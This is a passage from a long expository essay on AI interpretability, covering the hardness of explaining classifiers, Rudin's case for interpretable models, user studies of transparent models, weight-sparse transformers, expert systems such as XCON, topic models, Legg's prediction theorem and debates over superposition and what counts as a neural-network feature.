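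The theorems don't separate logic from neural networks, as the same garden shows. A logic program could contain the rule that a path is dark if the lamps at both ends are off, and the rule that the garden is lit if no path is dark. Both rules are clear, but finding the smallest change that lights the garden is exactly as hard as before. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) reports a related 2021 result by Wäldchen and colleagues about sufficient reasons that need to hold only with a certain probability. Finding them is NP^PP-hard, which is a very high level of difficulty, for classifiers written as lists of "or" conditions that must all be true. Together, the two garden rules have this form.

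Decision diagrams avoid the difficulty by showing every route to an answer, but there may be a great many routes. If a fast program could turn every lamp network into a decision diagram, the bottom-up method would then solve the lamp problem quickly. So there is no such program unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, and for some functions nobody will be able to build the diagram.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies the same questions for ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models. The lamp problem shows that an ensemble can be hard to interpret even when each of its models is simple. Suppose each path has a small decision tree that checks its two lamps and votes yes if either is on. With 50 paths and 49 more trees that always vote no, a yes majority requires every path tree to vote yes. Each tree takes seconds to read, but finding the fewest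 lamps that flip the majority is the lamp problem again.

*Additive Models Explained* (2025) covers models that add up a separate function of each input. With yes-or-no inputs, these models are equivalent to perceptrons because each function has only two values. A program can therefore find the minimum change by ranking the inputs by how much flipping each one would move the total. *ExplAIner* (2026) presents a language for asking such questions about classifiers and adds the maximum change allowed, which is the largest number of inputs that can flip without changing the output. For the wet-path device this number is two, because the rain could stop and someone could retract the awning without triggering a warning.

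Another extension deals with the fact that the smallest change in the original questions may produce an input that would never occur. *Hard to Explain* (2024) adds a context indicator, a second model that determines which inputs count as realistic. This can make a trivial model hard to explain. Suppose a one-question decision tree checks only whether the garden gate is open, and a neural network classifies a situation as realistic if the gate is closed or every path is lit. If the gate starts closed and the lamps are off, the smallest realistic change that flips the answer is to open the gate and light every path with as few lamps as possible, so explaining the tree involves solving the lamp problem.

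### When the known algorithm is too slow

Bayesian networks are not among the three classes in the theorems. Running a decision diagram is easy, and only some questions about it are hard to answer. But Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard, so computing even one probability can be infeasible.

The proof turns a logical formula into a network. For the formula "(A or B) and (not A or C)", the network has a node for each of A, B and C, each with probability 0.5 of being true. It also has a node for each bracket, whose table makes it true exactly when the bracket is true, and a final node that is true when both brackets are. Four of the eight ways of setting A, B and C make the formula true, so the final node has probability 0.5. In general, this probability is the fraction of settings that make the formula true, so it is above zero exactly when at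 least one setting does. Deciding whether such a setting exists is an NP-complete problem, so a fast method for exact inference would give a fast way to solve every NP-complete problem.

Approximation is also hard in the worst case, because even an estimate correct to within a factor of two would distinguish zero from a positive number. But if at most one route connects any two variables, ignoring the direction of the arrows, the work grows only in proportion to the total size of the tables. Although the pavement network has two routes from season to wet pavement, it is small enough that the work is still manageable.

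I think this weakens, but doesn't defeat, the argument that the inference algorithm comes with the model. A reader of an intractable probabilistic network still knows what quantity the system ought to compute. But the system will use an approximate method, such as random sampling, so the reader also has to know how far the approximation is from the right answer. A neural network, by contrast, produces its output in a fixed number of steps, but it is hard to say what those steps amount to.

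### Rudin's case for building interpretable models

Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that explaining opaque models after the fact is likely to perpetuate bad practices in areas such as healthcare and criminal justice, and can cause catastrophic harm to society. She recommends designing models that are interpretable to begin with. If an explanation agreed with the opaque model in every case, it could replace the model. If it is simpler and sometimes disagrees, the person relying on it doesn't know whether it is wrong in their case.

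*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) makes the same recommendation, and adds that it is unclear whether a high-stakes decision ever requires a black box. It counts a model as a black box if its calculations are too complicated for a person to understand or if it is proprietary. Explicit structure doesn't help people who aren't allowed to see it, so a secret scoring system with five rules is as opaque to a defendant as a neural network.

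The recommendation depends on finding an interpretable model that is as accurate as the opaque one. There is evidence that this is possible for decisions based on a modest number of meaningful inputs, as credit scoring and bail decisions usually are. It is much less plausible when the input is raw text or pixels.

Later evidence on explanations is mixed. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) measured how well people could predict a model's behavior before and after they saw explanations. One method, LIME, fits a simple model around a single case, and it helped people predict a classifier's outputs on tabular data. Another method, which compares a case with typical examples, helped people predict how the output would change when the input changed. No method clearly improved both abilities on text. People rated explanations that combined several methods among the best, but those explanations did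 not clearly help them predict anything. So some explanations are useful, despite the doubts Rudin's critique might raise, but people's ratings are a poor guide to which ones.

### Do people do better when they can see the structure?

Rudin's alternative needs testing too. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate New York City apartment prices with the help of a linear model, which had one coefficient for each input. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and square footage) or eight, and only some people saw the coefficients. Everyone saw the same apartments, the same predictions, and the names and values of all eight inputs. The experiment held the names constant and varied how much of the structure people could see, which is close to the question here.

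In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were much better at guessing its predictions than everyone else (p < 0.001). But those who saw all eight coefficients did worse than the other groups, including people who saw no coefficients.

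Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also expected people to follow the small transparent model more closely than the opaque eight-input model, but they found no significant difference (p = 0.5). Following the transparent model more closely would have been wise on ordinary apartments, where people's estimates were less accurate than the model's.

The most surprising result was about mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients corrected this less than people who couldn't. Three more experiments investigated why:

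| Experiment | Participants | Design | Correcting the model's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse with visible coefficients |
| 2 | 750 | The same, with prices divided by ten | Worse with visible coefficients |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before they saw the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Some people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | Worse with visible coefficients, but no significant difference for those who saw the warning |

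The likely explanation is information overload. People busy with the coefficients didn't notice that the apartment was strange, and a warning or an earlier look at the apartment mostly fixed this.

This result counts against the assumption that showing people a model's structure makes them better at using it. However, the participants were laypeople who spent a short time on one kind of model, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that experts or other tasks might give different results. They also point out that they designed the strange apartments by reading the coefficients and noticing the excessive value placed on bathrooms. This let them predict the failure, which would have been difficult with a black box. So transparency helped the people who examined the model in advance but not those who had to judge one case at a time.

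### Imposing structure on a neural network

Structure can come from a person's diagram, but researchers can also train a neural network under constraints that make it simpler to take apart. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In an ordinary (or dense) transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each unit is connected to many others.

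After each training step, their program keeps the largest weights in every weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. The fraction it keeps shrinks gradually over the first half of training, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 remains. The program also limits nonzero activations to about one in four.

The models learned to predict Python code, and Gao and colleagues tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a second program searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could still do the task with everything outside it frozen at its average value. Circuits from the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact badly damaged performance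 on its task.

The quotation mark circuit has only 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron is active at an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head, a component that moves information between positions, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the place where the closing mark belongs. Nobody assigned the neurons these roles in advance. The researchers could work out the roles, and so name the neurons, because the explicit structure had so few connections to follow.

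Another circuit determines whether the model ends a list with one or two closing brackets. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, and a later component tests whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. Very long lists also caused mistakes in dense models of similar ability. The apartment researchers had also predicted a failure from structure, using their coefficients, but Gao and colleagues did so for a trained language model.

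Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, and they don't expect models like this to ever match the most capable systems. In an online discussion, a member of the team called this range quite pessimistic because they had made little effort to be efficient, but still thought parity unlikely. Part of the problem is that chips are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers and gain little from scattered zeros. Understanding each of the three circuits they studied by hand also took a researcher roughly a day.

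There is also a dispute about whether the circuits are correct. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates the main results and presents evidence that the circuits don't reflect what the full model does. This could happen because the search program rewards any small set of parts that gives the right answers, even if it reaches them by a route the full model doesn't use. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing the other parts at their averages is an imperfect test, and that their circuits fail a stricter one that replaces irrelevant parts with values from other inputs.

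Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing tasks. They removed a weight, found the passages where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring the weight only where the rule did not apply recovered no more than 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. They repeated the test on ten fresh samples of text.

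By this standard, 15.0% of the nonzero weights sampled from the OpenAI model were reliably interpretable, compared with 9.6% in another sparse model, 1.5% in a dense model with the same design as that second sparse one, and 0.4% in a different dense model. Sparsity helped a lot, but about 85% of the nonzero weights sampled from the best model still failed the test. Some of those may matter for reasons that don't fit in a short rule.

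Restricting the activations instead may be more efficient. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, did not restrict the weights, but allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active at a time. To test a neuron, a language model described it from the text that activated it most, then used the description to guess whether the neuron would be active on other examples. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary transformer that predicted text equally well, and 50% for random guessing. Their results suggest that a layer with 8 active neurons needs to be only about 2.3 times as wide as one with 64 to perform equally well. But their model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories, so it is even less like a modern language model than the OpenAI ones.

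*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses larger models, with about 416 million weights, trained to predict steps in mathematical proofs. The share of weights set to zero ranges from none to 90%, so even the sparsest model has around 40 million nonzero weights. That is roughly the size at which Gao and colleagues found it difficult to keep their models interpretable, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists this as an unsolved problem.

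## Do logic and probabilistic models stay readable when they are large or learned from data?

Size also causes trouble for models that people wrote by hand, and the best-documented case is a commercial one. Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold computers that customers could order in a great many combinations, so someone had to work out how the parts of each order fitted together. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, DEC tried to write a conventional program for this and failed. It then invited John McDermott to write an expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. (He is not the McDermott who complained about wishful mnemonics.)

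*R1* (McDermott, 1981) describes a program that handled the relationships among the 90 or so components of a typical computer. The program contained enough knowledge of the job to determine what to do at each step, so it needed little trial and error. DEC's factories began using it regularly in January 1980, and it later became known as XCON. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95–98% accuracy and was thought to be saving DEC $25 million a year.

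### Why XCON became hard to change

Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON grew to 6,200 rules over seven years, and that about half of them changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but DEC found it increasingly hard to modify and developed a new rule language, RIME, to rewrite it in. The product knowledge was also too complex for one person to maintain, so the project divided the rules into modules and let each maintainer specialize.

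The difficulty comes from how the rules work together. XCON's rules all read and changed a shared workspace, where the system built up its answer. Suppose one rule adds a cabinet when the existing ones are full, and another assigns a power supply to each cabinet. Both are easy to read. If a maintainer adds a rule that puts a cooling unit in any free space, the cabinets fill up sooner, and the other two rules behave differently although nobody edited them. A set of 6,200 rules contains about 19 million pairs, too many for a maintainer to check.

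In Lipton's terms, XCON was decomposable but far from simulatable. DEC's engineers could still find the rule for a part, read it and rewrite it, which nobody can do with a large neural network, and they did this thousands of times a year. Much of that work came from changes to DEC's products, which would have forced changes to any system. XCON therefore shows that explicit rules become laborious to maintain at scale, but not that they become as opaque as a neural network's weights.

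Researchers found a different problem with MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing infections, when they built a program called GUIDON to teach medical students from its rules. They expected the rules to make sense to students because they came from experts. But MYCIN didn't record how the concepts in a rule were related, so GUIDON couldn't justify the rules. For example, a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children is easy to follow, but doesn't mention that the drug can discolor growing teeth. The experts' diagnostic strategy was also missing, except where it was implicit in the order of the concepts. Although the names in MYCIN's rules were accurate, students couldn't learn from the rules why an expert would follow them.

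### Topics that a model finds for itself

People chose every variable in XCON and MYCIN, so a topic model is a better test of what happens when a probabilistic model's variables are learned from data. A topic model is a kind of Bayesian network used to find themes in a collection of documents. The modeler specifies that each document is a mixture of topics and that each topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. Fitting the model to the documents determines the proportion of each topic in each document and the probability of each word in each topic.

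For example, suppose one topic gives the word "theater" a probability of 0.02 and another gives it 0.001. In an article that is 70% the first topic and 30% the second, the chance that any given word is "theater" is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0143. The fitting procedure searches for word probabilities and topic mixtures that make the actual words probable, without any topics specified in advance. A researcher might then name a topic "movies" because its most probable words are "play", "film", "movie" and "theater".

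Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, pointed out that researchers usually displayed a few of their topics or simply asserted that the topics were meaningful. They devised two tests:

- **Word intrusion:** people see a topic's five most probable words in random order, mixed with one word that is improbable in that topic but probable in another. They have to pick the odd one out. "Apple" is easy to spot among "dog", "cat", "horse", "pig" and "cow". If the five words have nothing in common, people can only guess, and will be right one time in six.
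- **Topic intrusion:** people see the title and opening sentences of a document along with four topics, each shown as eight words. The model gave three of the topics a large share of the document and the fourth a small one. People have to find the fourth.

Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to 8,447 *New York Times* articles and 10,000 Wikipedia articles, with 50, 100 or 150 topics each time. They also measured how well each model predicted the words of unseen documents. The correlated topic model, which allows some topics to occur together more often than others, came first in five of the six comparisons on one measure, the average rank a model gave to the words that actually appeared. But its topics did worst on both tests with people.

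More broadly, models that predicted unseen text better tended to score lower on word intrusion. Adding latent variables improved prediction but made each variable harder to recognize, and Chang and colleagues suggest that topics become less useful to people as they become more fine-grained. The evidence from topic intrusion was more mixed, because scores for the other two kinds of model barely changed with the number of topics.

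One topic from the newspaper articles included "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight people who saw it picked "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had included that word in the topic. People's judgments also differed from the model's output for documents that covered many subjects. The two mostly matched for the Wikipedia article on the Lindy Hop, a dance, but not for the article on books, which covers history, science and commerce.

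This is good evidence that a probabilistic model's fit to data doesn't guarantee that its variables mean anything to people, but it has limits. Chang and colleagues note that the correlated model may have done badly partly because of the test, since the intruding word could come from a closely related topic. The correlated model also predicted only slightly better than the most common kind of topic model, giving unseen words about 4% more probability on average on Wikipedia with 150 topics. People did much better than chance overall, finding the intruding word roughly 65% to 80% of the time.

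Topic models have this success partly because every topic connects directly to ordinary words, so a reader can always look at its word list. In a model with several layers of latent variables, some would connect only to other latent variables. To find out what those represent, a reader would have to work through the layers in between, as with a neural network.

Even a model without latent variables can become hard to read when it learns from many inputs. Suppose a linear model predicts how wet the pavement is from two rain gauges that almost always agree. Weights of 1 and 0, 0.5 and 0.5, or 3 and −2 all give nearly the same predictions. If training produces 3 and −2, more rain in the second gauge seems to mean drier pavement. KDnuggets' *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (2015) argues that with thousands or millions of correlated inputs, such effects are so hard to untangle that linear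 models aren't clearly more interpretable than deep networks.

### Does it matter how many parameters there are?

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who agrees with the main point of *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, raised the objection about 5 and 5,000 unlabeled parameters. He finds it plausible that a problem could need fewer unlabeled parameters with a probabilistic program than with deep learning. A probabilistic program is computer code that describes a probability model, as the pavement tables do on a small scale. If the program needed 5 unlabeled parameters and the deep learning system needed 5,000, the program would obviously be easier to interpret.

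But if the models have a trillion and a quadrillion parameters, neither is interpretable, and calling one "less interpretable" gives the wrong impression. Reading the smaller model at one parameter per second would take about 32,000 years, and reading the larger would take 32 million. Byrnes thought Wentworth should have claimed only that logic and probabilistic systems can also be giant, inscrutable messes. He wanted the essay to distinguish today's probabilistic programs, which have a handful of meaningful parameters, from what they would become if researchers scaled them up to general intelligence.

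Another commenter expected a flexible probabilistic model to need about as many parameters as a neural network, except in two situations. The modeler may understand the process well enough to rule out most possibilities, as in a physics experiment, or the data may be so noisy that a simple model captures everything there is to learn.

The pavement network needs only eleven numbers because Pearl's example assumes that nothing else matters. A real pavement also dries faster in wind, stays wet under trees and can freeze. A model that predicted all of this would need many more numbers, whether they were in probability tables or in a neural network's weights.

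### Does the difficulty come from the world?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, has complained that modern AI consists of giant inscrutable matrices (grids of numbers). In a comment on Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Byrnes asked what the alternative was supposed to be, and whether the source code of a human-written AI would contain facts such as "tires are usually black".

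If a logic program has to cover every case, someone has to write them all down, including the different types of tires, the ones that aren't black, and the black ones that look brown because they are muddy. The code would be very long and complicated. Programmers have tried something similar with Cyc, a decades-long project to write common-sense knowledge as logical statements, which critics call a failure.

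If the code doesn't contain such facts, it must be a learning algorithm that discovers them. The algorithm might be short and clear, but so was the one behind GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The unreadable part of GPT-3 is the 175 billion numbers that training produced. Byrnes doesn't see how it would help to replace them with 175 billion arrows in an unlabeled causal diagram, where a typical arrow would connect two numbered nodes with a weight of 0.034. A much smaller model isn't realistic either. An average adult knows about 20,000 words, so a model with 175,000 parameters would have fewer than nine per word to cover everything the adult knows about it.

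*Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, makes the related argument that matrices may be the most readable way to build general intelligence. It starts from the observation that every generally intelligent system we know of consists of a huge number of simple, connected units. Animals became more intelligent by adding neurons, and neural networks overtook the specialized translation and image recognition systems that programmers had spent decades building.

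Among systems of this kind, matrices are comparatively easy to study. Brains run on neurons that fire at different times, which would be very hard to interpret, and in a network built from physical components, even measuring the strength of one connection might be difficult. Researchers can copy a digital network exactly, stop it at any point and read any number in it. 1a3orn lists several successes, such as finding a neuron that responds to Catholicism and editing a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome.

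1a3orn then argues that the remaining difficulty comes from the subject matter. A different kind of model, trained on all human writing until it predicted text as well as GPT-4, would also be very hard to interpret at first. People can write about anything that exists or could exist, so the model's internal variables would have to represent a whole understanding of the world.

The first step is weaker than the rest because the only general intelligences we know of are brains and, arguably, large neural networks. The networks' matrices are easier to read than brains, but there are no other known examples to compare them with. 1a3orn concedes that this doesn't prove intelligence has to work this way.

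The complexity of the subject matter only partly explains why large learned models are hard to read. It sets a minimum on how much there is to understand, but it doesn't determine how each piece is represented inside the model. An encyclopedia covers the whole world, and any single article in it is still readable. Gao and colleagues' sparse and dense transformers learned from the same kind of data, so something other than the subject matter made the dense ones harder to read.

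### What Legg's theorem does and doesn't imply

Wyeth supports the pessimistic view with a theorem from Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* The theorem is about predictors, which are programs that read the beginning of a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg measures the complexity of a sequence or predictor by the length of the shortest program that produces it. He proves that a predictor that can learn every sequence with complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least n minus a constant that doesn't depend on n.

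For any given predictor, the proof constructs a sequence that defeats it, by making each digit the opposite of the predictor's guess. For example, a predictor might guess 0 first and then always repeat the last digit. The first digit is then 1, so the predictor guesses 1 next, and the second digit is 0. The resulting sequence is 101010…, and the predictor is wrong every time.

For every predictor, a program can generate a sequence that always contradicts its predictions. This program is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor and an instruction to flip its answers. A predictor of length 500 therefore fails on some sequence with a complexity of not much more than 500, so it can't learn every sequence up to complexity 1,000.

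Wyeth applies this to language models. The code that trains a transformer is fairly simple, but people care about how the trained model performs, and that model can pick up new patterns from the text it is given. The theorem suggests that a model able to learn a very wide range of patterns this way has to be complicated. He calls the essay intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification.

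The theorem covers predictors that learn every sequence up to some complexity, which no practical predictor needs to do. A predictor that always guesses 0 will eventually learn a sequence of a million random digits followed by endless zeros, even though that sequence is far more complex than the predictor. Most patterns in the world might be ones that a simple learner can find.

Legg also shows that the sequences that require a complex predictor are practically impossible to compute. One short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program produces the nth digit in fewer than 2^n steps, which includes anything a real computer could generate. But after seeing 100 digits, this predictor runs every program up to 100 digits long for 2^101 steps each, about 6 × 10^60 steps altogether.

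So a short predictor can be extremely general if it has unlimited time. The theorem still applies to measures of complexity that count running time, but then a predictor can qualify as complex by being slow instead of long. A practical system doesn't have time for such a search, so it probably has to store a lot of what it knows. This argument is plausible and close to Byrnes's point about tires, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Legg writes that limiting the predictor's resources as well makes the analysis much harder.

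Length is also a poor measure of readability. A phone book with a million entries has very high complexity in Legg's sense, because no short program can produce all the numbers, yet anyone can use it. The digits of π look like noise, although a short program can generate them. The theorem also doesn't favor neural networks over other models, since the same lower bound on complexity would apply to a probabilistic program that predicted equally well.

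Wyeth gives a separate reason to expect noise. A fully compressed file looks random, because any remaining pattern would allow further compression. If understanding is a kind of compression, then a mind that has understood a lot might look random from the outside. This would be a serious problem for interpreting a fully compressed network, but trained networks are far from that limit, since engineers routinely shrink them by storing each weight with fewer digits, with little loss in performance.

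### Building blocks that keep their meaning

In an exchange with Byrnes, a researcher who works on probabilistic programming made the best case for structured models at scale. The researcher granted that a system that learns programs from data may well produce uninformative variable names, but argued that a person designs the set of programs the system can choose from and can build that set out of pieces that each mean something.

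Feras Saad and colleagues (2019) built a system that learns models of measurements over time. Each model is a program that combines parts such as a linear trend, a repeating cycle and a sudden change. If the system produces ten equally plausible programs for a household's daily water use, and nine contain a repeating cycle, the household can conclude that its water use is periodic with a probability of about 90%. Which parts appear depends on the data, but "cycle" means the same thing in every program. Brenden Lake and colleagues (2015) built a similar system that represents each handwritten character as a small program for drawing it.

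Saad's system avoids the problem that Chang and colleagues found in topic models, because it can't blend a trend with a cycle into a component that has no name. A topic can be any list of word probabilities, so a topic model can mix words about taxis with words about legislation if that improves the fit.

Byrnes accepted that a small model of handwriting could be readable, but he doubted that a program that models the whole world would have a readable structure. Such a program might be a billion times more complicated, covering everything from the color of tires to fashion rules to when a mathematician should try a particular inequality. He also didn't see how anyone could automatically attach English names to a brilliant physicist's intuitions.

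The researcher answered with examples of models that are both large and readable. Unity is a game engine that simulates physical scenes. RenderMan is the program the film studio Pixar uses to calculate how light forms an image. GLEAMviz simulates how epidemics spread across the world. Perhaps no single person understands any of these programs completely, but people wrote them and can find and change the part that handles shadows or air travel.

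These examples show that useful models don't have to be opaque. They are a weaker answer to Byrnes's dilemma, because users supply most of the facts. RenderMan contains rules about how light bounces off surfaces, which apply equally to tires, faces and fruit, but an artist specifies that a particular tire is black. The general laws are compact, and the long list of exceptions that worried Byrnes is in the users' scenes and data.

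The researcher agreed that the hard part is getting computers to write such models, and said the methods for this were at an early stage. The researcher also expected structured programs to perform worse than neural networks at recognizing low-level visual patterns, but not necessarily at describing how the parts of a chair fit together.

Language models could supply some of the missing names. Researchers have trained them to restore sensible names to code whose names were deliberately scrambled, and the probabilistic programming researcher expected this to work on automatically written programs too. A long program gives a language model more clues than the renamed pavement network does, since each variable's name has to make sense everywhere it appears. But the suggested names are still guesses, and someone would have to check them against what the data measured.

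### Would a readable learning algorithm or goal be enough?

Some people accept that a capable system's knowledge will be unreadable, but think this matters less if its other parts are clear. One participant in the discussion of Yudkowsky's complaint hoped for a system in which one part would turn observations into beliefs in a known format, another would choose actions, and an explicit formula would score the outcomes. Even if there were billions of beliefs, people would still know what kind of thing a belief was and what the system was trying to achieve, and could prove theorems about how the parts behaved.

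Another participant compared this to computer security. Programmers who want a secure program use a restricted style that makes certain mistakes impossible, because it is much harder to prove anything about an arbitrary program once it is written. Even short programs can be very hard to analyze. For example, a program can take any positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat until it reaches 1. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved the Collatz conjecture, which is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. A reader pointed out that computers have checked every number up to 2^71, so the program is known to reach 1 from any starting number that fits in 64 bits.

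Like the lamp network, the Collatz rule is easy to read but hard to answer questions about. Wyeth doubts that a short, elegant learning algorithm would be any safer once it had learned a great deal and modified itself. Transformers are already trained on a simple goal, predicting the next piece of text, but we can't tell from that goal what the trained model will try to do, because training can produce a system with aims of its own. He suspects that elegant algorithms would have the same problem, though he thinks a deeper understanding of intelligence would probably help people choose safer goals.

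Legg proved that no fixed system of mathematical axioms can prove that a predictor learns every sequence up to a given complexity, once that complexity passes a threshold. He put the threshold at around 1,000 for reasonable choices of axioms. So we can't prove that a learner is extremely general, but we may still be able to prove narrower properties, such as that the program never sends data over a network.

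Today's language models don't have the separate parts that this hope depends on. Training mixes their knowledge and their way of making decisions together in the same weights. One participant hoped that researchers could still find something in a trained network that works like a goal and replace it with one they had written. But the new goal would have to refer to things in the world, such as people and what happens to them. The network represents those things only in its unreadable part, so researchers would first have to find the representations there and check that its representation of a person matches what we mean by one.

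## What counts as a feature of a neural network?

A single neuron, which is one unit of a layer, can correspond to a recognizable feature, like the tree detector in Wentworth's essay, but usually it doesn't. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes neurons that respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemantic. In Inception v1, an image-recognition network, one neuron responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars, so we can't tell from that neuron alone which of the two is in the picture. In a small language model trained for the paper, one neuron responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website).

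A neuron can respond to several facts without the layer losing any of them. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to record whether it is raining and whether the sprinkler is on, each as 1 or 0. It could give each fact its own neuron, or it could store 0.71 × (rain + sprinkler) in the first neuron and 0.71 × (rain − sprinkler) in the second. In the second case, both neurons respond to both facts, but adding their values and multiplying by 0.71 gives back rain, while subtracting the second value from the first and multiplying by 0.71 gives back the sprinkler.

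Picturing the layer's activation as a point, with one axis per neuron, gives rain and the sprinkler each a direction. These directions are now at 45 degrees to the axes but still at right angles to each other. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a similar rotation to show that polysemantic neurons don't prove that a layer has too few neurons for its features. They also describe work in which random starting weights put several features on the same neuron and training left them there, even though there were enough neurons for all of them.

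Training can even favor mixed neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained models with only one neuron active at a time to prevent mixing, but many neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example in which a model has a single neuron, either on or off, and reads four equally common kinds of text, each always followed by its own next word. If the neuron turns on only for the first kind, the model gets that word right and has to guess among three words the rest of the time. Its average penalty, measured as for the rain predictor, is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron turns on for the first two kinds, the model always guesses between two words, which lowers the penalty to ln 2, or about 0.69.

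### Four definitions

The most intuitive definition of a feature is a property of the input that people recognize, such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". Researchers can test for such a feature by collecting examples with and without it. But this definition assumes that networks use the same categories as people. *In the context of AI interp. What is a feature exactly?*, a short forum post, compares this to expecting an alien brain to process things like a human one.

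Human concepts also have no fixed level of detail. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asks whether "dog" is a simple concept or a compound of all the breeds, and whether a network should have one feature for dogs, another for greyhounds, or both. He also points out that a network might count how many times it has repeated an internal step, as a program does in a loop. This count would affect the result but wouldn't correspond to anything a person could recognize in the input.

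*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) defines a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition doesn't depend on a human observer, so a texture that no language has a word for would be a feature if large networks always gave it a neuron. However, nobody can build a sufficiently large network to check, and the forum post objects that the definition doesn't explain which properties would get a neuron.

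Having more units available might also produce worse ones. Smith imagines a model that represents colored shapes using three color features and three shape features. A sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary, could learn those six features. With too many entries, it might instead learn a separate entry for each of the nine combinations, such as "red circle". A very large network might similarly use a separate neuron for each combination.

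Most researchers treat a feature as a direction in activation space. Bricken and colleagues approximate each activation as a fixed baseline plus a sum of directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. This definition covers the rotated example, where rain has a clear direction but no neuron of its own. But even a layer with two neurons has infinitely many directions, so the definition needs another condition, such as that few features are active at once. Bricken and colleagues don't take a position on whether networks are really composed of features or features are just a convenient way to describe them.

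A feature could also be an internal variable that later computation uses. Smith applies Wittgenstein's idea that meaning is use, taking a feature's meaning to be its use in the network. This definition includes the loop counter and excludes information in a layer that has no effect on later computation. But later layers use the cat-and-car neuron too, so use alone doesn't separate natural units from arbitrary mixtures. A feature's use may also vary with context. Smith found features in small language models that seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in one kind of sentence, but many of them looked more specific in the text that activated them most.

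A lot of confusion comes from showing that a feature meets one definition and concluding that it meets another. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. The lowest requires that the activations help predict a property. Higher levels require finding the feature's actual direction, or changing the feature and seeing the network's behavior change as expected. The highest requires an account that predicts the effects of changes it wasn't fitted to.

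### The linear representation hypothesis

The direction definition is usually combined with a claim about how networks work, the linear representation hypothesis. In the notation of Shi and colleagues, it is

h(x) ≈ ρ₁(x)w₁ + ρ₂(x)w₂ + … + ρ_d(x)w_d

Here h(x) is the activation on input x, w₁ is the direction for the first property, and ρ₁(x) is how strongly x has that property. For example, if ρ₁ measures how French a text is, the activation for a half-French text should lie about half as far along w₁ as the activation for a fully French one.

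Smith distinguishes a weak version, in which directions represent some or many of the features a network uses, from a strong version, in which they represent all or the vast majority of them. He thinks there is considerable evidence for the weak version, because researchers keep finding such directions. But a method that searches for directions will find directions, so we can't learn much from its successes about whatever the network represents in some other form.

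Some research plans depend on the strong hypothesis. If every feature is a direction, and every direction has one meaning that people can understand, then a long enough catalog of directions would completely describe a model, and people could check it for anything dangerous. Smith calls the second condition the monosemanticity assumption. It could fail even if the strong hypothesis is true, because many directions might, like the loop counter, lack a single meaning that people can understand. One reader of his essay noted that current techniques can't distinguish this case from one where the strong hypothesis is false.

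### How two features can share one dimension

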